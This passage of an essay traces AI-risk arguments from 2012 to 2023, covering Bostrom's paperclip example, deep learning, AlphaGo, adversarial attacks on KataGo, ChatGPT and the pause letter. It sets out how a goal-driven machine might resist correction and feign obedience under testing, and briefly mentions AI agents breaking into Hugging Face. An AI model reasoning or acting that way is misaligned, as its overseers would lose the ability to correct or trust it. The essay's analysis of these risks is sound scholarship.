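Journalists simplified the story further. The day after the announcement, The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said that the centre would study robots taking over the world "Terminator style". The Independent ran a similar headline, *Will machines kill mankind?* The announcement did not mention robots, and Price had stressed that hostility was not the problem. He compared people's position with that of gorillas, which are dying out because humans run the environment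 to suit themselves.

Price gave his own reasons in the *New York Times* two months later. He argued that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, since a brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on little energy and evolve by mutation from whatever existed before. Engineers do not face those limits, so he thought machines might one day do what brains do, faster and better. He challenged anyone who thought this impossible to say how far up the evolutionary scale a machine could get, whether to a fish or an early mammal, and then to name something biology did next that no machine could ever do.

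The challenge is effective against people who think machines can *never* match human intelligence, but not against someone who thinks they will take three hundred years, because she doesn't have to draw a line anywhere. Price hardly claimed otherwise. He disclaimed expertise, said he had not seen a strong case for Tallinn's level of pessimism, and endorsed Tallinn's comparison of the centre's work to wearing a seat belt. A seat belt makes sense even when an accident is unlikely, but it is also cheap, and the comparison doesn't help a society decide how much to spend on a danger nobody can estimate.

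### From the last invention to the last event

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013 with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. The title drops both "need" and the condition, but in the text Barrat took more care with Good's sentence than almost anyone else had. He quoted it first in the usual shortened form and then in full, with the condition in italics. He complained that writers on the subject almost always leave out the condition and the opening sentence about human survival. He also explained that Good used "last" to mean an end to the need to invent. Readers had to reach the chapter on Good to find this original meaning alongside the warning given on the cover.

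The next version of the claim referred to the last event in human history instead of the last invention. It appeared on 1 May 2014 in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the *Independent* by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, with Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used a new Johnny Depp film to argue that people should not dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

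| Text | Wording | Condition about control |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "the last invention that man need ever make" | The machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it |
| *The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993 | Good's sentence in full, followed by his shorter one | In the first quotation only |
| University of Cambridge, 2012 | the "last invention" that mankind "will ever make" | None |
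| Barrat, 2013, title | "Our Final Invention" | None |
| Barrat, 2013, text | Good's sentence, first shortened and then in full | Good's condition, in italics |
| Hawking and colleagues, 2014 | the biggest event in human history, which "might also be the last" | People must learn to avoid the risks |

People would survive their last invention, perhaps comfortably, but not the last event in human history. Hawking and his co-authors did attach a more sensible condition than Good's. Good relied on the machine to tell people how to control it, whereas they asked people to find out beforehand.

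### Why a machine might resist correction

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He tried to show why people would lose control of a superior machine, whereas most earlier texts had only asserted that they might. He had already worked out the central steps of this argument in an academic paper.

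Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at planning and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. Bostrom argued that such a machine might understand everything people say about what is worthwhile and still not be motivated by it. Even if a fully rational being would have to care about morality, a machine could lack that kind of rationality and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

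He then argued that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, which he called instrumental convergence. Surviving, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources usually help a machine achieve whatever goal it has.

Suppose engineers have built a capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, then realize their mistake and plan to give it a better goal. If the machine cooperates, it makes 10,000 paperclips before the change and none afterwards. If it resists and wins, it makes a million. If it resists and loses, the engineers scrap it at once and it makes none. Resisting therefore serves its current goal better whenever its chance of winning is above one in a hundred. The machine would not need to fear death or resent the engineers to resist. Telling it that the goal was a mistake would not help, because even if it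 agreed about what the engineers meant, cooperating could still mean 990,000 fewer paperclips.

By the same arithmetic, testing might not reveal the problem. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, the machine does better by cooperating, so engineers could watch it for years and see only obedience. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned in 2010 that unsafe machines might imitate benevolence until they became powerful.

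Gary Marcus, a psychologist who discussed Barrat's version of this argument in October 2013, objected that existing AI had no drive to preserve itself or collect resources. He was right about the AI of the time. A chess program, for example, does not resist being switched off, because it only calculates moves on the board. But Bostrom had avoided the word "drive" for this reason. He noted that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, yet most do it because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want. The argument applies to a machine that can plan about the world in general, including the people who might switch it off, so the chess program is little evidence either way.

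A better objection is that neither thesis establishes what goals real machines will have. The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom wrote in a footnote that it is not a claim about how easy a given goal would be to build in. If engineers made a machine that wanted people to be able to correct it, instrumental convergence would help them, since the machine would protect that goal too. Bostrom also listed cases in which an agent would willingly change its own goals. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others who could inspect it would trust it.

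So the danger depends on whether engineers can give a machine the right goal before it is strong enough to resist. Bostrom feared that solving this "control problem" would take longer than building the machine. Human values are harder to write down than simple goals, so he compared a superintelligent machine to the fairy-tale genies who grant a wish exactly as it was worded. His book opens with a fable about sparrows that look for an owl chick to raise as a helper. They put off working out how to tame an owl because finding an owl egg seems hard enough.

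He also thought people might get little warning. In an example Khatchadourian reports, researchers work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot. Bostrom said the brains of the village idiot and the scientific genius are almost identical, so the next step might be trivial. This repeats Good's remark about the baby Newton and has the same weakness, which is that even a slight difference between two brains can be very hard for engineers to reproduce.

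Bostrom admitted in the book that many of its points were probably wrong and added in an endnote that he did not know which ones, but few of the people who later quoted him were as cautious.

### A mass audience

Although dense, *Superintelligence* reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books for August 2014. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, recommended it on Twitter that month and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it and told an audience in China that he could not understand people who saw no problem with AI.

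These endorsements made the warning famous without adding much evidence for it. Neither Musk nor Gates offered a new argument, and several of the scientists who spoke up already belonged to the same small group. When the University of Cambridge (2014) publicised the *Independent* article, it noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. The article gave four examples of non-profit institutes doing serious research on the subject, including CSER and Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute. The Cambridge philosophers and leading scientists had been working together, though a newspaper reader in 2014 might have thought they had reached the same conclusion separately.

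Tim Urban used his popular blog, Wait But Why, to explain the idea to people unlikely to read Bostrom's book. Urban (2015) titled the second essay of *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* "Our Immortality or Our Extinction". He pictured intelligence as a staircase on which people stand a short way above chimpanzees, which can neither build a skyscraper nor understand that anybody built one. On this staircase, a machine two steps above people would be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees, and people would not understand what it was doing even if it tried to explain.

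That part of the essay helpfully shows why a machine that only thought faster than people would be less strange than one that thought better. Urban's account of the explosion is much weaker. He wrote that a machine might take years to climb the chimpanzee's step, hours to climb a step once it is above people, and later jump four steps every second. He gave no reason for these speeds. They assume that each improvement makes the next one far easier, and Good's argument also lacked this premise about returns.

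Bostrom, the best-known author of the warning version, went back to the wording of Good's promise, including the verb "need". In a TED talk in March 2015 he called machine intelligence "the last invention that humanity will ever need to make", and then spent much of the talk on how people could lose control of it. He saw no contradiction between the promise and the warning, since he told an audience at the Royal Society that it would be tragic if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity.

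### The open letter and OpenAI

In January 2015 Tegmark brought AI researchers, lawyers and people working on AI safety to a private meeting in Puerto Rico. Someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fights. The participants produced an open letter, which many prominent researchers signed, calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then pledged ten million dollars for such research, and academics applied for the money.

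The letter is good evidence that safety had become a respectable subject for AI researchers, but weak evidence that they believed in an intelligence explosion. Somebody who worried only about unreliable driverless cars could sign a call for robust AI, and Khatchadourian found that most researchers were busy with near-term problems of that kind, such as privacy, unemployment and weapons. Bostrom feared that these problems would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", although he saw some use in building ties with the people working on them.

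In December 2015 Musk, the investor Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory whose backers pledged a billion dollars. Its stated purpose was to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole. Altman had written that year that *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI, so two of the founders had taken Bostrom's warning seriously and responded by trying to build the technology themselves. Vinge's argument about competition helps explain that choice. If somebody is going to build the machine whatever governments do, a worried person may prefer to be the one who builds it. But every new laboratory founded for this reason adds a competitor, which gives the next worried person the same motive.

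### What sceptical researchers said

Many AI researchers thought these warnings were a distraction, and they could point to robots that still had trouble opening doors. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called the discussion ridiculous because AI was "eons away". Another leading researcher compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars.

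Most of this disagreement was about dates. Etzioni told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible expected anything like real AI within five to ten years, but that most computer scientists saw no reason it couldn't happen eventually. He accepted that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. The comparison with Mars also concedes that the problem could arise eventually, but it is flawed because overpopulation there would build up slowly, giving settlers generations to react. If Bostrom was right that progress might look harmless until the last step, people who waited for visible trouble would have no time left to react. The researchers needed to show that warning signs would appear early enough, and predicting a distant date does not show that.

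Russell answered them with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell's point was that a breakthrough can come overnight, even when the greatest expert in the field rules it out. The story is a fair warning against certainty, but it is a single case, and people remember it because the expert was wrong. They rarely retell the many cases in which experts correctly said a breakthrough was not coming.

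Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, thought people were turning to an end-of-days story to cope with being human, rather than debating technology. Bostrom's background gives this some support. He had spent years among transhumanists, who hope that technology will overcome death, and he had paid a company to freeze his body when he died. That may explain his early interest in superintelligence, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine built to make paperclips would resist correction.

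### Did deep learning cause the warnings?

The warnings hardly relied on deep learning, although they came at about the same time as two of its successes. AlexNet, the neural network that convinced many researchers of deep learning's power, won an image-recognition contest a few weeks before the Cambridge announcement, and DeepMind's Atari-playing system followed in 2013.

The Singularity Institute's 2010 paper described powerful AI as mainly a software problem that would need new insight. In Cambridge, Price and Tallinn argued from the steady growth of computing power and from the fact that evolution had produced thinking matter. In his newspaper article, Price even treated the "poor record of A.I. so far" as an objection he had to answer. Hawking and his co-authors did appeal to recent progress, but their examples were self-driving cars, digital assistants such as Siri, and the IBM computer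 that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 without deep learning.

Barrat came closest, writing that artificial neural networks, trained on massive amounts of data, would probably play a big part in AGI. He also worried that nobody understands what happens between their inputs and outputs, and concluded that nobody can ever predict their output or prove them safe. That conclusion goes too far, since anyone can run a network to see what it does with a given input, but it is hard to know in advance what it will do with all the inputs nobody has tried. Still, Barrat's is the only one of these texts that warns about the method itself.

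Bostrom's book grew out of a chapter in a larger work on threats to humanity, which he was already writing when AI researchers met at Asilomar in California in the late 2000s. A passage quoted in *Book Review* (2026) gives an example of the technology he had in view, programs for the board game Go that combined a search method with machine learning. By 2012 they had reached the level of a very strong amateur and were improving by about one rank a year.

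Deep learning helps explain why AI researchers began to listen. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, organised the Asilomar meeting to consider the long-term effects of success in AI. Most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and the co-organiser Bart Selman described the general mood as "it's not going to happen". David McAllester, however, was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

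By the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, several developments had surprised researchers. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that building a machine that could describe the content of a picture would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a deep-learning system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, no longer felt that there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew.

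The two meetings are hard to compare directly because Horvitz had gathered AI researchers to examine an idea from outside their field, while Tegmark invited people who already worked on AI safety, including Bostrom. By 2015 there were also new institutes and a bestselling book, and Musk's money came soon afterwards. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), which is critical of the doom argument, gives Bostrom's book more credit than any other for moving AI safety "from 'silly' to 'serious'". The book's effect is hard to separate from that of deep learning, because the two reached the public at almost the same time.

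In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), a machine-learning researcher complains that the public took the book to be about machine learning, whether or not Bostrom meant it that way. The confusion mattered because Bostrom's argument concerns agents that pursue a goal into the future and make plans to achieve it. The networks that were impressing people in 2015 labelled photographs and recognised speech, but did not make plans.

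## Deep learning's early successes and AlphaGo, 2012 to 2016

Three years before photograph-labelling networks began to impress the public, most AI researchers had no use for them. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes a later remark by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on the method, that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" such networks until a contest in 2012.

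### AlexNet

In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, research groups trained programs on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs and tested them on new ones. A program could guess five of 1,000 categories for each picture, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. The lowest error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011.

In 2012, AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. (Some accounts give 15.3 per cent, but according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), that figure belongs to a version trained on extra pictures.) AlexNet was the only entry to use deep learning, which was then unfashionable, and it made over a third fewer errors than the runner-up. Older methods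 had stalled, with the runner-up barely matching the previous year's winner. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent, just below the 5.1 per cent measured for a human. The researchers warned that this did not mean machines saw better than people in general. Some of the human errors came from not knowing that a category existed or from having to tell apart 120 kinds of dog, rather than from poor eyesight. The winning error rate had fallen to 2.25 per cent by 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers retired that part of the contest.

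### The Atari player

AlexNet could label images but could not choose actions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) described a network that learned to play 1980s video games from the screen and the score alone. The researchers worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought soon afterwards.

The network looked at the last four frames of the game and estimated how many points each joystick action would eventually bring. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it took a random one, which let it discover moves it had underrated. After each action, a training program worked out a better estimate:

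points just won + *γ* × (the network's highest estimate for the next screen)

*γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less than immediate ones. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the network estimates that moving left is worth 2 points. It moves left, wins 1 point, and now estimates that its best next action is worth 3. The better estimate for moving left is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so training moves the estimate from 2 towards 3.7. Over ten million frames, these updates gradually carry the effect of a reward back to the actions that led to it, even much earlier ones.

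Researchers had reason to doubt that this would work. The program TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by a similar method twenty years earlier, but similar attempts at chess, Go and draughts were less successful, and many people concluded that backgammon was a special case. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for seven games. Their program beat all earlier learning programs on six and an expert human player on three. A 2015 version covered dozens of games. A few games remained difficult, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020.

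According to a widely shared video of the Atari player at Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best tactic. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, replied that it had no idea what a wall or a tunnel was. He cited an experiment in which one of its successors failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a barrier in the middle of the screen. A person who understood tunnelling would need only a minute to adjust. The learning method worked on many games, but what it learned about a game did not carry over to slightly changed versions of that game.

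### The Go forecasts

Go was a harder target. The Future of Life Institute (2016) roughly estimated that chess has about 35⁸⁰ possible sequences of moves, a 124-digit number, and Go about 250¹⁵⁰, a 360-digit number. Go players also find it hard to explain why a position is good, so programmers could not simply write those reasons into a program. In 2014, *Wired* called Go the ancient game that computers still can't win.

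DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015, but the company kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. That day *Nature* published an article, which Scientific American reprinted as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, with predictions for a March match against Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles. Toby Manning, who refereed the match against Fan, said players had felt that computers would need about ten more years to reach professional level.

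| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for beating a top player |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue | 2007 | About ten years |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | "Maybe ten years" |
| Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* | 2014 | About a decade, if programs kept improving at the same rate |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program solved draughts | January 2016 | Lee to win in March, but a machine could do it within a year or two |
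| Hajin Lee, International Go Federation | January 2016 | 50 per cent for AlphaGo in March |
| Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website | 8 March 2016 | 65 per cent for AlphaGo |

Lee expected to win in a landslide. He lost by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016.

Both forecasts from 2014 were about eight years too late. Bostrom had extended the trend of the existing programs and said that his date depended on it, but deep learning brought faster progress than that trend implied. Hsu's forecast, made in 2007, was off by only about a year, and by the eve of the match the forecasting website favoured AlphaGo. People who followed the subject closely had already been surprised in January, when they learned that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

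Go shows that experts sometimes underestimate AI, and that past progress with an old method is a poor guide to progress with a new one. It doesn't show that forecasts of AGI, such as those researchers gave in a survey later in 2016, were also too late. Moravec and Good had made forecasts that were too early.

### How AlphaGo learned

1. DeepMind began with about 30 million moves from 160,000 games that strong players had played on an internet server. A network learned to predict which move the human would make next.
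2. That network then played millions of games against copies of itself. A training program strengthened the choices that led to wins and weakened those that led to losses.
3. A second network learned to look at a position and estimate each side's chance of winning.
4. During a real game, AlphaGo used the first network to pick out a few promising moves, imagined the replies, and used the second to judge the positions that resulted. It repeated this many thousands of times before choosing a move.

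The last step is a limited kind of planning, which the photograph-labelling networks could not do. It also explains why commentators who assumed AlphaGo was playing for a bigger lead mistook some of its moves for blunders. The program chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would take a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty.

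In the second game, AlphaGo's 19th stone, known as move 37, was a move most professionals would never have considered. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the match, called it creative. In January, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had said he looked forward to seeing what AlphaGo would invent "within the constraints of the game of Go".

The AlphaGo match is limited evidence about general intelligence because Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner. A computer can therefore play many games quickly and always learn the result. A person who played five games a day for forty years would play 73,000, while AlphaGo played tens of millions against itself, hundreds of times as many. A drug researcher or a diplomat cannot practise like that, because each attempt may take years and people may disagree about whether it succeeded.

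AlphaGo's skill also didn't carry over to other games. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* named poker, where players hide their cards, as a game computers still could not win. A program beat top professionals at two-player poker soon afterwards, but it used a different method. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without human games to copy. That is better evidence of generality than AlphaGo's victory, although all three are board games with known rules.

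Self-play resembles Good's loop, since each version of the program provided a stronger opponent for the next. But people had designed the networks and the training method, and AlphaGo did not improve either design. It became better at Go but not at designing machines, the ability on which Good's argument depends.

### Seoul, Wuzhen and the West

The match mattered most in countries where Go is popular. Fan Hui told *Nature* that in China the game is "also a mirror on life", and in South Korea Lee was a national hero. The Korea Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest rank, for its "sincere efforts". Within days of the match, the South Korean government announced that it would spend a trillion won (about 860 million dollars) on AI research over five years. Lee retired in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

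In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Google held the event with Chinese officials, partly to repair relations after it moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010. Two months later, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A plan of that size takes more than two months to write, so Ke Jie's defeat can't have been its origin, though it may have helped win support for it.

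National pride mattered less in Western coverage, some of which turned to jobs. In *Fortune*, Morris (2017) expected the techniques behind AlphaGo to take over more and more human work, and mentioned Japanese insurance workers whom an AI system had replaced that week. Go players were often cheerful. Fan Hui thought AlphaGo had made him a better player, and his world ranking rose from 633 to about 300.

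### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how coverage of AI as a whole had changed, using more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. (Eric Horvitz had organised the Asilomar meeting.)

Fast and Horvitz kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and rated, on five-point scales, how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also ticked any hopes or fears it mentioned from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz dropped the irrelevant paragraphs, grouped the rest by article, and divided each year's count by the number of articles the newspaper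 had published that year.

The share of articles discussing AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worry about jobs also grew, while complaints that AI was making too little progress became less common after peaking in 1988.

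The rise began three years before AlexNet, so AlexNet cannot have started it. Fast and Horvitz point to earlier successes with neural networks and to a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. If that story contributed, some of the growth in coverage of loss of control resulted from a meeting where researchers discussed whether to worry about it. The data stop about three months after Lee's defeat, so they show almost nothing about AlphaGo's effect.

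The finding on loss of control is less certain than the other two. It comes from only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted even if only one worker ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticks were wrong. Mistakes spread evenly over the years would not produce a rising trend, but there were so few AI articles in the 1980s that a handful more or fewer could change the reported increase from a tripling to a doubling or quadrupling.

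One newspaper's archive, searched the same way for every year, can show what its editors thought worth printing, but not what its readers or the wider public believed. The search terms may also distort the trend, because a 1995 article about speech recognition might never have used the words "artificial intelligence", while a 2016 article about the same technology probably would. Fast and Horvitz also looked for mentions of loss of control in five years of posts from the discussion site Reddit and found a similar rise. That makes a quirk of one newsroom less likely, but Reddit users are not typical of the public, and many were probably discussing the same news. Fast and Horvitz suggest that the public increasingly believed dangerous AI might come soon, but a count of mentions can't establish that.

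### What the sceptics got right and wrong

Andrew Ng, a leading deep-learning researcher, was very confident in the technology and had little fear of it. In 2015 he compared fearing AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A year later he offered a rule of thumb, quoted by Marcus, that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Marcus objected that machines still failed at many one-second tasks, such as seeing that a turtle is not a rifle. The rule was an even worse guide for managers who used it to judge which tasks AI would not automate, since AI systems now write long computer programs. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, it is hard to argue that work on controlling AI systems can wait.

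In 2016, an expert panel convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reported that it saw no imminent threat to humankind from AI, and that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The first judgement was reasonable, and nothing in the next few years contradicted it. Nobody can properly assess the second, because the panel did not define "near future".

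In January 2018, Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, suggested that it might be "approaching a wall", and argued that AGI would need other techniques as well. He said that deep learning had no way to learn a new idea from a definition, such as that of a "schmister", a sister over 10 but under 21. He doubted that any training set could teach a machine how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning for questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

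Chatbots built on deep learning now handle all three, mostly because they learned from an enormous amount of text rather than from labelled examples. Progress did not stall where Marcus expected. François Chollet, whom he quotes, made a more defensible claim in December 2017, that returns were diminishing in vision and speech. On ImageNet, at least, hardly any errors were left to remove, but researchers could move on to language.

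Several of Marcus's other criticisms still hold. Deep-learning systems need far more data than people do, and nobody can fully explain how a large network reaches its answers. Whether AGI needs techniques beyond deep learning is still an open question, partly because it's unclear what counts as a separate technique. AlphaGo combined neural networks with an older method of searching through moves, so people who think deep learning is enough and people who don't can both cite it as support.

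The criticism that has held up best is that networks can fail badly outside the range of their training. Marcus illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, showing them only even numbers in binary form. They learned to repeat even numbers, including some they had not seen, but given 15 they answered 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had learned to end every answer that way.

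### How an amateur beat superhuman Go programs

A far stronger network can have the same kind of weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a freely available program that learned by self-play and is much better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

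The attacker, which ordinary amateurs could beat, won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72 per cent of the time.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs. People had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as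 Wang and colleagues knew, no one had noticed the weakness before the attacking program exploited it.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against the improved version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: practice on ring positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three. One attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the defender from the nine rounds, using less than 5 per cent of that defender's computing power, although defenders that searched further ahead were harder to beat.

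Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is why the program overlooks the ring. A program that practises only against itself has the same blind spots as its opponent, so the opponent never exploits the mistake.

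## ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton and the open letters of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Users could ask it for a poem, a recipe or a short computer program and form an opinion of the answer without knowing anything about AI. They could also look for its weaknesses themselves, whereas finding the weakness in KataGo had taken a research team, a second program and a strong amateur player.

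People had been using AI for years, mostly without noticing, such as when a streaming site picked their next video or an employer's software sorted their job applications. In ABC News' *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, called earlier AI "a largely invisible system" and said the new tools had set off both excitement and a great deal of anxiety. The public had watched AlphaGo but could not use it, and it could only play Go.

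ChatGPT could attempt so many tasks because of how OpenAI trained it. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, explained the method in the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023). Developers collect a huge amount of text, show a neural network a few words and have it predict the next one. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. To predict the next word of a chemistry textbook well, a network has to learn some chemistry, and the same is true of law or cookery. Such a network can also produce plausible but false sentences.

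Millions of people who had relied on newspapers and films now had some evidence of their own from using a chatbot, although an afternoon of use is poor evidence about superintelligence.

### GPT-4 and the "sparks" of AGI

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes their experiments with an early version of the model. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI because it handled mathematics, programming, medicine and law without special preparation for each. They also found that it was bad at planning ahead and could not keep learning from experience.

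Outside researchers had no access to the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested. They also could not check whether GPT-4's training data included similar questions, because OpenAI did not disclose that data. Even if Bubeck and his colleagues were right, a system that roughly matches people at many tasks is far from one that does all further inventing, and they did not claim that GPT-4 could design its successor.

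AI systems have long since surpassed GPT-4. By 2026 they were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, so any 2023 argument based on what chatbots couldn't do at the time needs rechecking.

### The pause letter

The Microsoft paper soon became evidence in a campaign. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cites the paper for the claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". (The institute dates the letter 22 March, but DAIR Institute (2023), a research group founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, gives 28 March.)

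Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and the institute's page now shows 31,810. Bengio wrote in his own post that he signed because of the "unexpected acceleration" of AI systems.

The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether anyone should risk losing control of civilisation. The fear of replacement is close to the warning version of the last-invention claim. The letter's notes list Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the letter contains no argument about machines designing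 better machines. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion impossible could still have signed out of concern about propaganda or jobs.

The letter's practical weakness was its threshold for the pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added to the confusion by describing a pause on models *larger* than GPT-4, since a smaller model with better training can be more powerful than a larger one. Six months was also very short, because the new rules were supposed to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" and Bostrom had feared that the control problem would take longer to solve than building the machine. None of the leading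 laboratories announced a pause in response.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped build AlexNet, did not sign the letter. He left Google in early May 2023, at age 75, and told reporters that he now regretted his work. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he gave his age as one reason for leaving. He also said he wanted to praise Google's conduct and would be more credible if he did not work there.

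In an interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted by Fortune (2023), Geoffrey Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become cleverer than people. He gave dates for both his earlier and his new expectations.

| When he said it | What he was dating | Estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, recalling his earlier view | General-purpose AI | 20 to 50 years | – |
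| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023, recalling his earlier view | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or longer | – |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 or less | 2029 to 2044, with a good chance by 2035 |

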